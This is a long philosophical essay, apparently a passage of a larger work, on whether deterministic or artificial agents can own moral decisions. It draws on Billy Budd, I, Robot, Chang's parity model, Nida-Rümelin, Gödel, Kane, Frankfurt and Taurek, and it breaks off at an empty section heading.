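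Winch's claim that he could not have condemned Budd is also partly a prediction, and it may be wrong. He never commanded a warship, and people who are safe often mispredict what they would do in danger. In Vere's cabin, with a restless crew outside, he might have found that he could condemn Budd after all. His argument doesn't strictly depend on the prediction being true of him, because it requires only one serious person who would have found condemning Budd impossible. But a person can be wrong about what is morally possible for him, and may find out only when he actually has to decide.

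### Another captain, another verdict

The argument implies that Budd hangs if Vere commands the ship and lives if Winch does, and that neither captain would be making a mistake. This is alarming for Budd, whose life then depends on who happens to be in charge.

On Winch's view, a captain may not decide however he likes. A captain who found it "impossible" to acquit Budd because he disliked stammerers would be basing his verdict on something irrelevant, and he would be wrong by a standard that applies to every captain. A captain who condemned Budd without a second thought because he wanted his breakfast would be wrong by the same standard. These limits rule out prejudice and carelessness but still leave room for Vere and Winch to disagree, since both are serious and attend to the right things.

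Even if neither captain does wrong in reaching his own verdict, their remaining disagreement may still wrong Budd. He might have no quarrel with Vere's conscience but object that a man's life should not depend on any particular person's conscience. (The same objection applies to inconsistent verdicts among judges, discussed later with the sentencing judge.) A machine that applied one rule on every ship would remove this objection. So what makes the choice Vere's own does not help Budd and may well harm him. Winch's argument therefore supports the dignity of the person deciding, if it supports anyone's.

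### From Gaita to the moral machine

The Australian philosopher Raimond Gaita developed a related idea that he calls the personal in ethics. Sparrow (2021), in *Why machines cannot be moral*, uses it to argue against building machines that resolve ethical dilemmas. He begins with three men who each take advice.

Adam's father, Zack, is in a coma after a car accident. If the doctors stop treatment, Zack will probably die and his organs could save three people. If they do everything possible, he will probably live another ten years in worse health. Zack is a utilitarian philosopher who argued all his life for doing what is best for the greatest number, though he often favoured his own family. Adam loves him and doesn't know what to do. A friend recommends an app, trained on ethics journals and interviews with professional ethicists, that very accurately reproduces the advice a panel of experts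 would give. Adam does what the app suggests and sleeps well. In two other cases, Brian uses an app to calculate the repayments on a mortgage, and Charles lets a recommended mechanic decide how to fix his car.

Sparrow thinks that Brian and Charles act sensibly, and that Adam's behaviour is a caricature of moral reasoning. Anyone could do Brian's sum, and the answer doesn't depend on Brian being the one who needs it. But the problem of what to do about Zack is Adam's own. If Brian's app makes an error, he can console himself that he relied on the best source. If Adam comes to think that he was wrong to let his father die, he will feel remorse for what he himself did.

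The way a person thinks also matters differently in the two kinds of problem. Lazy thinking may lead an engineer to a wrong answer, but if the answer happens to be right, the laziness doesn't make it any less right. For Gaita, shallow or sentimental thinking about a moral question is itself a way of being wrong, and compassion is a way of being accurate. Adam could therefore go wrong even if the app recommended what a wise son would have done.

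Sparrow doesn't object to asking for advice, but he thinks the weight of moral advice depends on who gives it. A woman who once had to make the same decision about her own father may have something to say to Adam, while a stranger who glibly spoke the same sentences would not. We tell the two apart by what we know of their lives and by their faces and voices. Vere chooses his advisers in a similar way. He privately worries that one of his officers, a good-natured man who enjoys his dinner and sleeps soundly, might not be reliable in a tragic dilemma. Vere also behaves as Sparrow thinks a person must. He shares the decision with his officers as far as custom allows, but Melville makes clear that Vere remains ultimately accountable.

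Sparrow then argues that we can't distinguish a wise machine from a foolish one, because machines have no expressive faces and bodies, and no lives that could show whether they understand what is at stake. He infers that neither "wise" nor "foolish" applies to machines, and that a machine can advise Adam only in the way a book can. For machines that decide rather than advise, he adds that a dilemma can be someone's own only if it makes sense to imagine that person feeling remorse, with a life that guilt could ruin or forgiveness transform. He finds this unintelligible in the case of a machine, and concludes that its designers or users face the real dilemmas and are responsible for what it does.

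The example of Adam is a weaker case against machines than it first appears, because he would have been just as shallow if he had telephoned the panel of ethicists and done whatever they said. His fault is that he hands his problem over and stops thinking about it. If he had read the app's reasons, argued with them and then decided, using the app would have been no worse than consulting a good book.

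The requirement of a face and body is also doubtful. People can take moral guidance from the letters of writers who died centuries ago because they know something about how those writers lived, which suggests that the life matters more than the face. Sparrow requires only that remorse be intelligible, and he needs this weaker requirement to account for Vere. The dying Vere murmurs Budd's name, and Melville's narrator suggests that he does so without remorse. Vere's decision was still his own, because we understand what it would have been for him to regret it.

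Unlike Winch, Sparrow denies that two people facing Adam's dilemma could decide differently and be "equally right". He also holds that moral questions must have right and wrong answers, since otherwise any choice would be as good as any other and struggling with them would be pointless. That does not follow. If staying and leaving are on a par for Sartre's student, neither is the one right answer, but betraying his neighbours would still be wrong, and he still has good reason to think carefully about what he is giving up. Sparrow's position does not need step 1, and his objection to machines concerns who can own a decision and does not mention determinism.

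### Making a reason

Chang thinks a person can sometimes make it true that he should choose one option, whereas Winch speaks of finding out what he must do. *Hard Choices* (2017) distinguishes two sources of reasons. Given reasons come from facts outside a person's will, such as the fact that the student's mother depends on him. Will-based reasons exist because the person has committed himself to something. When the given reasons leave two options on a par, Chang thinks a person can commit himself to a feature of one of them and so create a reason he did not have before. He may then have most reason to choose that option.

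A commitment in this sense differs from a promise because a person can make it alone and it can end at any moment. A promise needs someone to receive it, and it works by triggering an existing reason to do what one has led others to expect. Someone who commits to a life with George can find the next day that she no longer stands behind that commitment, although by then she may have promised to marry him and so taken on obligations that are harder to end.

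Chang argues in three steps that commitments create reasons. First, she says that willing something to be a reason is different from believing, wanting, intending or planning anything. Second, someone who wills this presupposes that it can succeed, just as someone who stipulates a meaning for a new word presupposes that the word can come to have it. Third, she finds it implausible that such an act would only trigger a reason that some outside principle had already laid down. She concludes that if commitments change our reasons at all, they must be the source of new ones.

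The weak point is the "if", because a man who casts a spell also presupposes that spells can work. Stipulation is a better comparison than a spell, since we know that people do give words new meanings. But we know this from how other people go on to use the words, and a commitment that needs no recognition from anybody has no similar test. A sceptic can say that the person who commits to George has the same reasons as before and has only stopped looking for alternatives.

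For Chang, a commitment can decide between two options only if the given reasons leave them on a par, so nobody can will himself a reason to murder. On this view, Vere's commitment to naval discipline could make hanging Budd the better choice only if hanging him was already on a par with sparing him. If Budd's innocence decisively outweighs the danger of mutiny, sparing him is the better choice whatever Vere's commitments.

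Chang's view fits step 2 much better than Winch's does. Before the person commits, the reasons leave the matter open, and the commitment closes it. But this openness concerns reasons, not causes. Chang says explicitly that the freedom she has in mind need not make us first causes of anything. A person could make such a commitment even if it had a complete physical explanation, so her argument doesn't support objecting to machines on the grounds that they are deterministic.

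### A machine that hands the choice back

In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang rejects the proposal that machines should only assist human decisions. She doubts that anyone could enforce such a rule worldwide, and points out that algorithms already decide which news people read and who gets a mortgage. She proposes designing machines that detect when options are on a par and then ask a person. Detection matters to her because she thinks that, as far as the options themselves are concerned, a machine may always pick at random under uncertainty, incomparability or vagueness, but never under parity.

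Chang is trying this out with a team of engineers and philosophers at Oxford. Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model* describes a one-year project that uses simplified "toy" models. In its main example, a program sorts job applicants by set criteria. When two applicants come out on a par, it passes them to the hiring committee, whose members say which values matter most. Their answer settles the appointment and adjusts the program for later cases. The team is also prototyping an app that identifies a user's personal hard choices, goes through the values at stake and asks what the user is willing to commit to. In Cherwell's interview *Ruth Chang* (2026), she called detection a necessary fix for alignment, which means making AI systems act according to human values, and admitted that it would be expensive.

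The most common designs can't detect hard choices, according to Wang's *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025). The planner in a self-driving car, for example, usually reduces safety, comfort and progress to a single number, so it has no room for parity, like the program that would have sent Sartre's student to war over a few logs. Another method keeps every option that no other option beats on all counts, but this doesn't separate hard choices from easy ones. Wang's example is a choice between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake. The method keeps both options because only the second includes cake, yet nobody would find the choice hard.

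Learning from human behaviour has a similar limit. Someone who goes to Lisbon rather than Barcelona may have preferred Lisbon, picked it arbitrarily, or settled an initially hard choice by deliberating. The trip looks the same in all three cases, so a program trained on such records could not distinguish a commitment from an arbitrary choice.

Wang tentatively suggests a program that stores several weightings and marks a choice as hard whenever they disagree. This might detect some hard choices, but it may not detect the kind Chang has in mind. The weightings closely resemble Broome's sharpenings, and they would disagree in the same way whether the options were on a par or it was vague which was better. Chang thinks a coin toss is acceptable when it is vague which option is better, but not when the options are on a par, and the program could not distinguish the two cases. Somebody would also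 have to decide which weightings to include.

Handing the choice back is useful only if someone has time to make it. Wang notes that a self-driving car that passed every hard choice to its driver would be pointless and dangerous. A person who receives the choice may still fail to commit. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium* reports Chang's view that people who face hard choices either commit or drift. Someone can intentionally drift into living with Harry without committing to a life with him. A tired hiring committee that drifts towards the first name on the list has made a human decision without creating a new reason.

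Kozlovski (2023), in *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices?*, draws a stronger conclusion than Chang does. He says that in hard choices we are authors and not detectives, and that if we delegate them we give up the power to shape who we are. This is plausible for someone who lets a program choose her career because she can't face the question, but less so for someone who decides, after long thought, to let another choose for her. That decision can itself shape who she is. A novice who vows obedience to an abbess lets someone else make many of her later choices, but the vow may be the most important commitment of her life.

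### An artificial agent with a past

Suppose a ship's computer had advised the same crew for thirty years, remembered every decision, and repeatedly kept to a policy of mercy when changing it would have been easier. It would have a history and something like lasting commitments. Would its verdict on Budd be its own?

Laitinen and Sahlgren (2023) argue that fully autonomous robots lack the power to create reasons by commitment. Wang gives a more practical account. To resolve a hard choice rather than pick arbitrarily, an agent would have to change its own objectives by deliberating. Current agents lack the autonomy to do this, and giving it to them would involve trade-offs that are hard to assess. One trade-off is that a computer that could commit itself to mercy could also commit itself to severity, and the navy might not want a computer that could revise its own aims at sea.

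For Sparrow, a long memory would not be enough. The crew would have to be able to see the computer as something that guilt could ruin. If its owners could restore last month's backup after a bad verdict, it is hard to say what it would have left to regret. He thinks that a machine with the right kind of life among us might no longer clearly be a machine. He treats the lack of such a life as a very large obstacle, but his argument does not exclude an artificial agent merely because a program produces its decisions. Chang's account does not either, because it requires a will but not an undetermined one.

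### Whom a commitment binds

Chang's central examples are about careers, partners and desserts. In nearly all of them, the person who commits bears most of the consequences. A person who commits to philosophy may end up poor herself, whereas Vere's commitment to discipline would result in Budd's death.

A commitment needs no recognition from anyone else, so it is hard to see how it could give anyone else a reason. Vere's commitment might explain why Vere should hang Budd, but Budd could reply that he never committed himself to the discipline of the fleet and that the navy had forced him into service. If anything could bind Budd, it would be the law, which applied to him before he struck Claggart, no matter who was in command.

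The hiring committee faces a milder form of this difficulty. If its members commit to originality over reliability only after reading both applications, the rejected candidate may suspect that they chose the person before the value. Publishing the commitment in advance would address her suspicion, but the committee would then be applying a rule rather than making an open choice. Once the program uses the committee's answer, it will apply to later candidates a commitment that the members made about other applicants and may since have abandoned.

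Kozlovski extends the idea to whole societies, which might commit themselves to helping the worst off or those who would benefit most. This is more promising for decisions about other people, because the people affected may have taken part in the commitment. But it requires an explanation of how the wills of many people become one, and a vote or a statute looks more like a promise between citizens than the solitary act Chang describes.

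Budd seems to accept Vere's verdict, since his last words are a blessing on the captain. The blessing may have comforted Vere, but Budd gave it after the court had decided, and nobody had asked for his consent.

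## The robot in "I, Robot" and whether a deterministic machine can decide a dilemma

Sparrow and Chang allow, at least in principle, that a machine could make its own decisions. The German philosopher Julian Nida-Rümelin thinks that nothing running on algorithms makes decisions at all. One of his examples is the robot in the film "I, Robot", which faces a dilemma as serious as Captain Vere's.

In *I, Robot* (2004), a software system called VIKI has taken control of an army of robots and turned them against people. Sonny, a robot on the humans' side, is about to shut VIKI down with a kind of syringe when the psychologist Dr Calvin slips and hangs by her hands from a beam, a hundred metres up. Sonny can save her or stop VIKI, and he visibly doesn't know what to do. Spooner, a detective, shouts at him to save Calvin. (In the end Sonny avoids the choice by throwing the syringe to Spooner and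 rescuing Calvin himself.)

Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld (2022), in *Digital Humanism*, regard Sonny's helplessness as typical of machines. They argue as follows:

1. In a genuine dilemma both duties persist, so a person incurs guilt whichever one she fulfils.
2. The matter is too serious for her to roll dice between them.
3. There is much to be said for treating such dilemmas as a sign that moral deliberation in general is not computable.
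4. Digital computers are Turing machines and give unambiguous results.
5. So they cannot be a model of practical reason, the ability to weigh reasons and act on them.

Nida-Rümelin and Staudacher (2024), in *Philosophical Foundations of Digital Humanism*, also claim that a choice is a decision only if its content was not fixed beforehand. Staudacher applied this to machines in *Digital Humanism*, an interview with bidt, the Bavarian research institute where he works. He said that a spam filter does not decide that an email is spam, because people settled the criteria when they programmed and trained it. If he is right, no deterministic program could decide anything, including Sonny's dilemma.

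### What an unambiguous result can contain

Spooner distrusts robots because of an accident in which his car and another sank in a river. A passing robot calculated that he had a 45 per cent chance of survival and that Sarah, the girl in the other car, had 11 per cent. It pulled him out while he shouted at it to save her.

That robot reduced each option to one number and acted on the higher one. Nida-Rümelin claimed in Serviceplan's 2017 essay *Digital Humanism* that algorithms always need a single best solution. This is true of the robot at the river but not of algorithms in general.

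Suppose Sonny's program scores each option on two duties, one to Calvin and one to humanity. Saving Calvin scores (3, 1), stopping VIKI scores (1, 3), and standing still scores (0, 0). The program deletes any option that another option beats on one duty and at least equals on the other. This removes standing still but keeps the other two options, since each scores higher than the other on one duty. The program prints both, along with the duty each would leave unmet. Every time it runs on these scores, it gives the same unambiguous result, which is that the conflict has no resolution.

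Adding the scores would hide the conflict. Let *w* be the weight on the duty to Calvin and 1 − *w* the weight on the duty to humanity. Saving her is then worth 3*w* + (1 − *w*) = 1 + 2*w*, and stopping VIKI is worth *w* + 3(1 − *w*) = 3 − 2*w*. With equal weights, both come to 2. If saving Calvin improves slightly, from (3, 1) to (3.2, 1), its total rises to 2.1 and the program has Sonny save her. Adding scores has the same fault in the case of Sartre's student, where some firewood would have been enough to send him to war.

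Wang's suggestion of using several weightings avoids this. Suppose the program tries every weight from 0.4 to 0.6 and declares a winner only if the same option wins at every weight. At 0.4, stopping VIKI wins by 2.2 to 1.88, even after the improvement. At 0.6, saving Calvin wins by 2.32 to 1.8, so the program still reports a conflict. Unlike the deletion rule, it also gets Wang's example of the Holocaust and the piece of cake right. If the two options score (100, 0) and (0, 1), preventing the Holocaust wins at every weight.

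Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld would object to the numerical weights. They hold that the right to life cannot be compared with other values or with other lives, and that all optimisation depends on such comparisons. This is a serious objection to the weights, but the deletion rule does not need them. It requires only a judgement about which option is better for Calvin and another about which is better for humanity, without weighing Calvin against humanity. Somebody still has to make those two judgements, as any person in Sonny's place would.

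A better objection is that a robot can report a conflict without deciding it. Calvin is losing her grip, and a robot that prints two options has in effect chosen to do nothing. Its designers could add a rule, such as always saving the nearest person, but then they would have made the choice. This is a real limit, but a person whose reasons favor neither option also has to go beyond them. Chang thinks she does this by committing herself. Whether Sonny could do the same depends on whether he has a will, and the word "unambiguous" doesn't help to answer that.

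The ban on dice applies only to a machine that chooses by chance, so it doesn't count against a deterministic program either. It is therefore hard to combine the complaint that a machine is too fixed with the complaint that it is too random, because the only way to meet the first is to add chance, which invites the second.

### What "not computable" means

In mathematics, a function is computable if a single program gives the correct value for every input after a finite number of steps. The best-known function that is not computable takes a program and an input, and its value is "stops" or "runs for ever", depending on what the program would do with that input.

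Suppose a program *H* always correctly determined whether a given program would stop on a given input. Someone could then write a program *D* that takes the text of any program *P* and uses *H* to find out whether *P* would stop if it received its own text as input. *D* then runs for ever if *P* would stop, and stops if *P* would run for ever. Given its own text, *D* would stop if and only if it ran for ever. This is impossible, so *H* cannot exist.

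Every question in this example has a correct answer, since each program either stops or doesn't. *H* fails because no single program can answer all of them correctly. If a moral dilemma has no right answer, a program can't get it wrong, so there is nothing that could be uncomputable. The absence of a right answer therefore doesn't support the claim that moral deliberation is not computable.

A problem can also be uncomputable only if it has infinitely many cases. For any finite list of questions with correct answers, a program can store the answers in a table, even if nobody knows what they are. Sonny's dilemma on its own therefore cannot be uncomputable. If it has a right answer, either a program that prints "save Calvin" or one that prints "stop VIKI" gives it. We might not know which program is correct, but that would be a limit on our knowledge rather than on what computers can do.

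Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld, who insist in a footnote that what cannot be computed can still be justified, could reply that moral questions may have answers that people can support with good reasons but that no general procedure would find. This view is coherent, and it would be a reason not to trust a machine with moral questions in general. But it requires right answers, so it does not fit well with an argument that begins from cases in which every option leaves a person guilty and no resolution is satisfactory. If anything, these dilemmas are evidence that weighing reasons sometimes gives no verdict, and a program can report that too.

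### The appeal to Gödel

Their main support for the claim that no algorithm captures human thought is a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. It concerns formal systems, which are sets of axioms and rules from which a program could derive theorems. Gödel showed that for any consistent formal system with enough arithmetic, some arithmetical statements can be neither proved nor disproved within the system.

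He did this by constructing a statement *G* that is true if and only if the system does not prove it. If the system proved *G*, it would also prove that it had done so. That contradicts *G*, so the system would be inconsistent. So if the system is consistent, it does not prove *G*, and *G* is true.

In 1961 the British philosopher J. R. Lucas argued from Gödel's incompleteness theorem that a human mathematician is not a machine. For any machine proposed as a model of the mathematician, he reasoned, there is a statement *G* that the machine cannot prove but the mathematician can see to be true. In *Digital Humanism and the Limits of AI*, Nida-Rümelin (2022) cites Lucas and holds that the theorem can be interpreted as proof that the human mind does not work like an algorithm. He remains agnostic about the physicist Roger Penrose's further suggestion that consciousness may depend on incompleteness.

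The standard reply, which goes back to the American philosopher Hilary Putnam, is that the mathematician has seen only that *G* is true if the system is consistent, and the system can prove this too. To conclude that *G* itself is true, she would have to know that the system is consistent. She may know this about a simple system, but a system that could do everything a human mathematician can do would be enormously complicated, and nobody could tell by inspection whether it contained a contradiction. Real mathematicians also make mistakes and hold inconsistent beliefs, so the theorem may not apply to an accurate model of one.

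Nida-Rümelin also claims that even in elementary logic, proofs go beyond algorithms. This is only partly right. A program that works through all possible proofs in order of length will eventually find a proof of any statement that has one. But Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can also recognise every case in which no proof exists. Human logicians have no method that always succeeds at this either.

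Even if Lucas were right, his conclusion would not apply to Sonny. His argument concerns *G*, a true statement that a machine cannot prove but a person can supposedly recognise as true. A dilemma without a right answer contains no such truth that Spooner could recognise but Sonny could not.

### Whether anything is left to decide

The claim about fixed outcomes doesn't depend on mathematics, so it needs a separate answer. Staudacher put it in terms of knowledge, saying that if the result of a choice is known in advance, there is nothing left to decide. But in *Digital humanism*, an article for the same institute, he writes about an algorithm's rules, which a programmer sets in advance or which develop in training from specified inputs and outputs. Someone can know those rules without knowing the result they will produce.

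Nida-Rümelin's argument from innovation has the same weakness. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, he argues that if people were deterministic machines, we could in principle foresee every future discovery, and a discovery already foreseen is no longer new. This is a good argument against anyone who claims they can predict all future knowledge. However, causes could determine what an inventor will think of next year without anyone being able to predict it.

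So the claim has to be about outcomes that are fixed, whether or not anyone knows them, and it matters how they are fixed. Suppose a hypnotist has made sure Anna will tell Paul the truth about his father, whatever she concludes. Her deliberation is then pointless, and she seems to have nothing left to decide. Suppose instead that the past fixes her answer through her deliberation. She remembers her father's face, thinks about what Paul would want, and tells him. If she had found a letter from her father releasing her from the promise, she would have deliberated differently, and sooner. The past fixes her answer in both cases, but her thinking is irrelevant only in the case of the hypnotist.

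Nida-Rümelin would say that in the second case Anna finds out what she was always going to do, as a pupil finds out that 8,911 divided by 7 is 1,273. But the quotient would be 1,273 even if the pupil never did the calculation, whereas Anna would not have told Paul if she had not come to the conclusion she did. She also cannot treat her answer as settled while she is still looking for it, which explains why a decision feels open to the person making it. This explanation requires an open outcome but not causal indeterminism.

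Sonny's program could also fix his act through a process that weighs Calvin against humanity. The fixed outcome alone doesn't show that this process isn't deliberation, though there may be other reasons not to call it that.

In *What is digital humanism*, Nida-Rümelin accepts that if we were digital machines, open-ended deliberation would not exist and personal responsibility would be obsolete. His contrast between Spooner and Sonny therefore depends on human choices not being fixed. Nida-Rümelin and Staudacher argue that physics no longer supports universal determinism, because even Newton's physics allows breakdowns in determinism and modern physics is irreducibly probabilistic. Physicists dispute the second point, since some interpretations of quantum mechanics are deterministic. Even if modern physics is irreducibly probabilistic, this gives people chance, which Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld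 do not count as freedom, since they say that a machine driven by probabilities is no freer than a deterministic one. Their argument therefore requires human choices that are neither fixed beforehand nor mere chance.

### Kane's torn decisions

The philosopher Robert Kane made one of the most detailed attempts to describe such a choice. In *Libertarianism*, Kane (2009) defends the libertarian view that free will exists and is incompatible with determinism. He argues that a free person must be the ultimate source of at least some of her own purposes. If everything about her traces back to causes before her birth, she is not the ultimate source of anything.

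In Kane's best-known example, a businesswoman on her way to an important meeting sees an assault in an alley. She has moral reasons to stop and help, but her ambition gives her reasons to keep going. Kane thinks the two sets of reasons correspond to two competing networks in her brain. In his view, their conflict amplifies small undetermined events among her neurons, so the past doesn't determine which network will prevail. She is trying to do both, so whichever she does, she succeeds at something she was trying to do, for her own reasons. According to The Information Philosopher, a website on the free will debate, Kane's point is that she can take responsibility either way.

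Kane compares her with an assassin whose arm may twitch at the last moment. Whether he hits his target is undetermined, but if he does, nobody would excuse him just because he might have missed.

The causal version of step 2 requires this openness, but Kane finds it in fewer decisions than step 2 implies. He thinks that torn decisions form a person's character, and that she can be responsible for later acts even if her character determines them. If Vere had made himself a strict officer through earlier struggles, his verdict on Budd could be free even though it was never in doubt. The businesswoman's choice isn't a dilemma in the strict sense, because most people would say that she ought to help. Her case therefore combines causal indeterminism with a right answer.

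If Kane is right, people sometimes have a freedom that no deterministic machine could have. His view requires that brains amplify undetermined events at the moments he describes, and nobody has established that they do. It also doesn't settle whether a machine with an undetermined component could have this freedom (discussed in the case of a coin toss beside a language model).

### The luck objection

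Critics doubt that the undetermined part of such a choice helps the person who makes it. In *Libertarian Free Will and the Physical Indeterminism Luck Objection*, Moore states the general worry that if nothing about the agent determines whether she acts, then whether she acts is beyond her control and so a matter of luck.

Peter van Inwagen, an American philosopher who himself believes in undetermined free choices, illustrated this worry in 2000. He imagined a woman deciding whether to lie, and a God who repeatedly returns the universe to its exact state just before she decides. If we apply this to Kane's example, the businesswoman stands at the alley a thousand times with the same thoughts, character and efforts. In about half of the replays she stops to help, and in the rest she hurries on to her meeting. Since everything about her is the same up to the moment of choice, nothing about her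 explains why she stops in one replay and not in another. Van Inwagen suggests that after watching enough replays, we would conclude that her choice was a matter of chance.

Kane replies that luck would excuse her only if she had not been trying to bring about the result. This shows that she can be responsible for stopping. It doesn't explain why she stopped in this replay and not in the next, because she was making the same two efforts in both.

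The philosophers McCall and Lowe think they can explain that difference. They deny that reasons explain a choice only if they make it inevitable. On their view, deliberation is a continuous undetermined process in which a person gives weight to her reasons, and her choice then follows from the weights. The replays would differ because in some she came to care more about the victim. But all the replays began from the same state, so the objection can be repeated about the weights. McCall and Lowe say that critics who repeat it are assuming what they need to prove, namely that an undetermined event in someone's thinking cannot be her own doing. The two sides then disagree about what counts as an explanation, and another example is unlikely to persuade either.

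Randolph Clarke, another American philosopher, makes a related objection that is harder to answer. He says that a person exercises exactly the same active control on a theory like Kane's as on a theory that accepts determinism. The Information Philosopher replies that the agent controls which actions she considers. But a person can control that in a deterministic world too, if what she considers depends on what she cares about. If Clarke is right, the businesswoman's choice is hers because of her reasons and efforts. The undetermined events in her brain make it possible for her to have done otherwise, but they do not give her more control over what she did. A defender of the five-step argument would then have to explain why that possibility alone gives her choice a dignity that Sonny's lacks.

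### Frankfurt's case against the need for alternatives

In 1969 the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued that a person can be responsible without having been able to do otherwise. In a case of the kind he used, a neurosurgeon has secretly put a device in the businesswoman's brain. He wants her to help the victim, and if she shows any sign of deciding to walk on, the device will make her decide to help. She thinks about the victim and decides to help without showing any such sign, so the device does nothing. She could not have decided to walk on, but the device played no part in what she did, so she seems to deserve the credit.

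Nida-Rümelin and Staudacher reply that her responsibility depends on when the surgeon intervenes. If he waits until she has decided, she had a free choice between two alternatives. If he intervenes while she is still deliberating, the decision is his and she is not responsible for it. Both points are correct, but Frankfurt's argument is about the case where the surgeon never intervenes. In that case she decides for her own reasons, yet she could not have decided otherwise if he was ready to intervene while she was deliberating.

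Libertarians, including Kane, have a stronger reply. The device needs some early sign of what she will decide, such as activity in one part of her brain. If the sign guarantees her decision, the decision was already fixed when the sign appeared, and a libertarian will not agree that she is responsible for it. If the sign doesn't guarantee it, she might still have decided to walk on before the device could stop her. Defenders of Frankfurt have tried to build cases that avoid this problem, and philosophers still disagree about whether any succeed.

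Frankfurt's case is therefore unlikely to persuade a committed libertarian. For anyone else, it is good evidence that having alternatives matters less than it seems, because removing them doesn't change how the businesswoman came to help. If so, Sonny's lack of alternatives doesn't disqualify him either, and we would have to look at how he came to act.

Martin Luther reportedly told his judges that he could do no other. The philosopher Daniel Dennett treats Luther's refusal to recant as a free act without alternatives. List (2025) disagrees in *Can AI systems have free will?* He argues that Luther could have recanted, but only by abandoning his values, which he was unwilling to do. The same could be true of Winch, who says he could not have condemned Budd.

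### Responding to reasons

Compatibilists hold that people can be free or responsible even if the past and the laws of nature fix everything they do. Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld describe compatibilist freedom as the ability to fulfil one's wishes, wherever those wishes come from, and object that a person must also choose her own goals to be the author of her life. This is a fair objection to the simplest versions of compatibilism, because an addict who gets his drug fulfils a wish that he may hate having.

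Later versions answer the objection. The American philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza proposed that a person is responsible for an act if it comes from a process of her own that responds to reasons. Whether it does depends on what it would have done in other circumstances. If the businesswoman had noticed a film crew in the alley, she would have realised that the assault was staged and gone to her meeting. A man with a compulsion to steal would take the watch even with a policeman beside him. Only her process responds to reasons, even if the past has fixed what each of them actually does.

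This is close to what Nida-Rümelin himself values. He defines freedom as the possibility of following the reasons one finds better after weighing them. Compatibilists could accept this definition and deny only that the weighing has to be undetermined.

On their view, whether a machine can decide depends on whether it responds to reasons, not on whether it is deterministic. A thermostat responds to temperature, but it would be odd to say that it has a reason to turn the heating on. According to Nida-Rümelin, no existing program responds to reasons any more than a thermostat does. He relies on a thought experiment by the American philosopher John Searle, in which a man who knows no Chinese sits in a closed room. People pass him questions in Chinese, and he follows a rulebook in his own language that tells him which symbols to send back. His answers convince a Chinese speaker outside that he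 knows the language, but he understands neither the questions nor the answers.

A common reply is that the man is only one part of the room, and that the whole system might understand Chinese even though he doesn't. Either way, the argument is about understanding, not openness. If the rulebook sometimes told the man to roll a die to choose between two replies, he would understand no more than before. If Sonny doesn't understand what it would mean for Calvin to fall, that is a good reason to deny that he can decide her fate, whether or not the events in his circuits are determined.

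List goes further than most compatibilists, because he holds that free will requires alternatives and that a deterministic system can have them. He sets three conditions: the system is an agent that acts on something like beliefs and desires, it has several courses of action open to it, and those beliefs and desires make the difference to what it does. He applies the second condition to the agent, not to its physical parts. A description of Spooner's beliefs and desires fits many different arrangements of his neurons, some of which would lead him to do one thing and some another. So relative to that description he has alternatives, even if his exact physical state allows only one result. List judges whether a system meets the conditions by asking whether the best explanation of its behaviour treats it as an agent with choices.

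Sonny would probably pass. List doesn't claim that present AI systems do, although he cites the philosopher Frank Martela, who argues that some agents built on language models already have a functional kind of free will. An incompatibilist will object that Spooner's alternatives exist only because the description leaves out the details that determine what he does. List replies that economics, history and the law all explain people at this level, so we have as much reason to believe in choices as in anything else those disciplines rely on. He also quotes Dennett's observation that a human being consists of trillions of cells, each a mindless mechanism. Having mindless parts therefore doesn't rule out free will in a computer any more than it does in us.

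### Who chose the robot's purposes

In the most difficult case for compatibilists, the American philosopher Derk Pereboom imagines a man who resembles a robot. Neuroscientists have programmed this man, called Plum, from the beginning of his life to reason selfishly. Plum weighs his reasons as competently as other selfish people do, concludes that he would gain by killing a man, and kills him. Most people hesitate to blame Plum. Pereboom argues that Plum does not differ in any relevant way from someone whose genes and upbringing fixed the same reasoning, so we should not blame that person either. He concludes that if determinism is true, nobody is responsible in the sense that makes people deserve blame, and he doubts that undetermined events would make them responsible. If he is right, neither Spooner nor Sonny has the freedom that this kind of responsibility requires, so any difference between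 them must be in something else.

Compatibilists can accept the unwelcome conclusion that Plum is to blame, or they can say that his history matters, because other people designed him to think as he does. Fischer and Ravizza require the process behind an act to be the person's own, and she makes it her own partly by coming to see herself as the source of what she does. A compatibilist who takes history seriously can therefore still distinguish people from machines, because nobody designed Spooner's values for a purpose, whereas engineers usually choose a machine's goals.

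Nida-Rümelin and Staudacher make much the same point when they distinguish strong autonomy, the ability to set one's own goals, from weak autonomy, the ability to choose only the means. Nagl (2022), in *Digital Technology*, bases a similar distinction on Kant. He compares algorithms to Kant's imperatives of skill, which specify the means to an end but not whether the end is good. A doctor trying to cure someone and a poisoner trying to kill someone need equally reliable instructions of this kind.

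Sonny's maker, Dr Lanning, gave him the ability to disregard the laws that bind other robots, which looks like strong autonomy. But Lanning also built him to play a part in a plan against VIKI, just as the neuroscientists built Plum to be selfish. If that history makes Sonny's choice less his own, it is because somebody else chose his purposes, and replacing some of his circuits with undetermined ones would not change that.

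## Coin tosses, language models and whether chance supplies the openness

A coin is the simplest device with an open outcome, but nobody thinks that it decides anything. Even so, some philosophers hold that a coin toss can be a good way to settle who lives, and the physicist and philosopher Alexei Grinbaum has proposed that machines facing dilemmas should choose at random. The language models behind chatbots usually make random draws already when they write an answer.

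### Taurek's coin

Suppose a rescuer can save either five people from drowning or one other person, but not all six. Most people would save the five. The American philosopher John Taurek wrote in "Should the Numbers Count?" (1977) that he would perhaps toss a coin. Barnett (2021) says in *Save the Five* that no paper challenges our convictions more forcefully than Taurek's.

Taurek starts from the idea that a loss has to be a loss to somebody. If five people each break an arm, nobody suffers five broken arms. A man rescuing vases from a fire should take five rather than one, because he cares how much of value is left afterwards. But Taurek thinks caring about people means caring about what each of them stands to lose, and one person stands to lose as much as any of five others. A rescuer who can't save all six can give each the same chance by tossing a coin, and Taurek thought the same if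 it were fifty against one.

Tossing a coin saves three people on average (half of five plus half of one), two fewer than saving the five. Taurek could reply that nobody experiences an average. Each of the five can also complain individually, without summing their losses, because the toss cuts each person's chance of survival from certainty to a half. But without a toss, the one has an equal complaint, because her chance falls from a half to zero. This leaves Taurek's original question of whether five equal complaints outweigh one.

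### A chance as part of what people are owed

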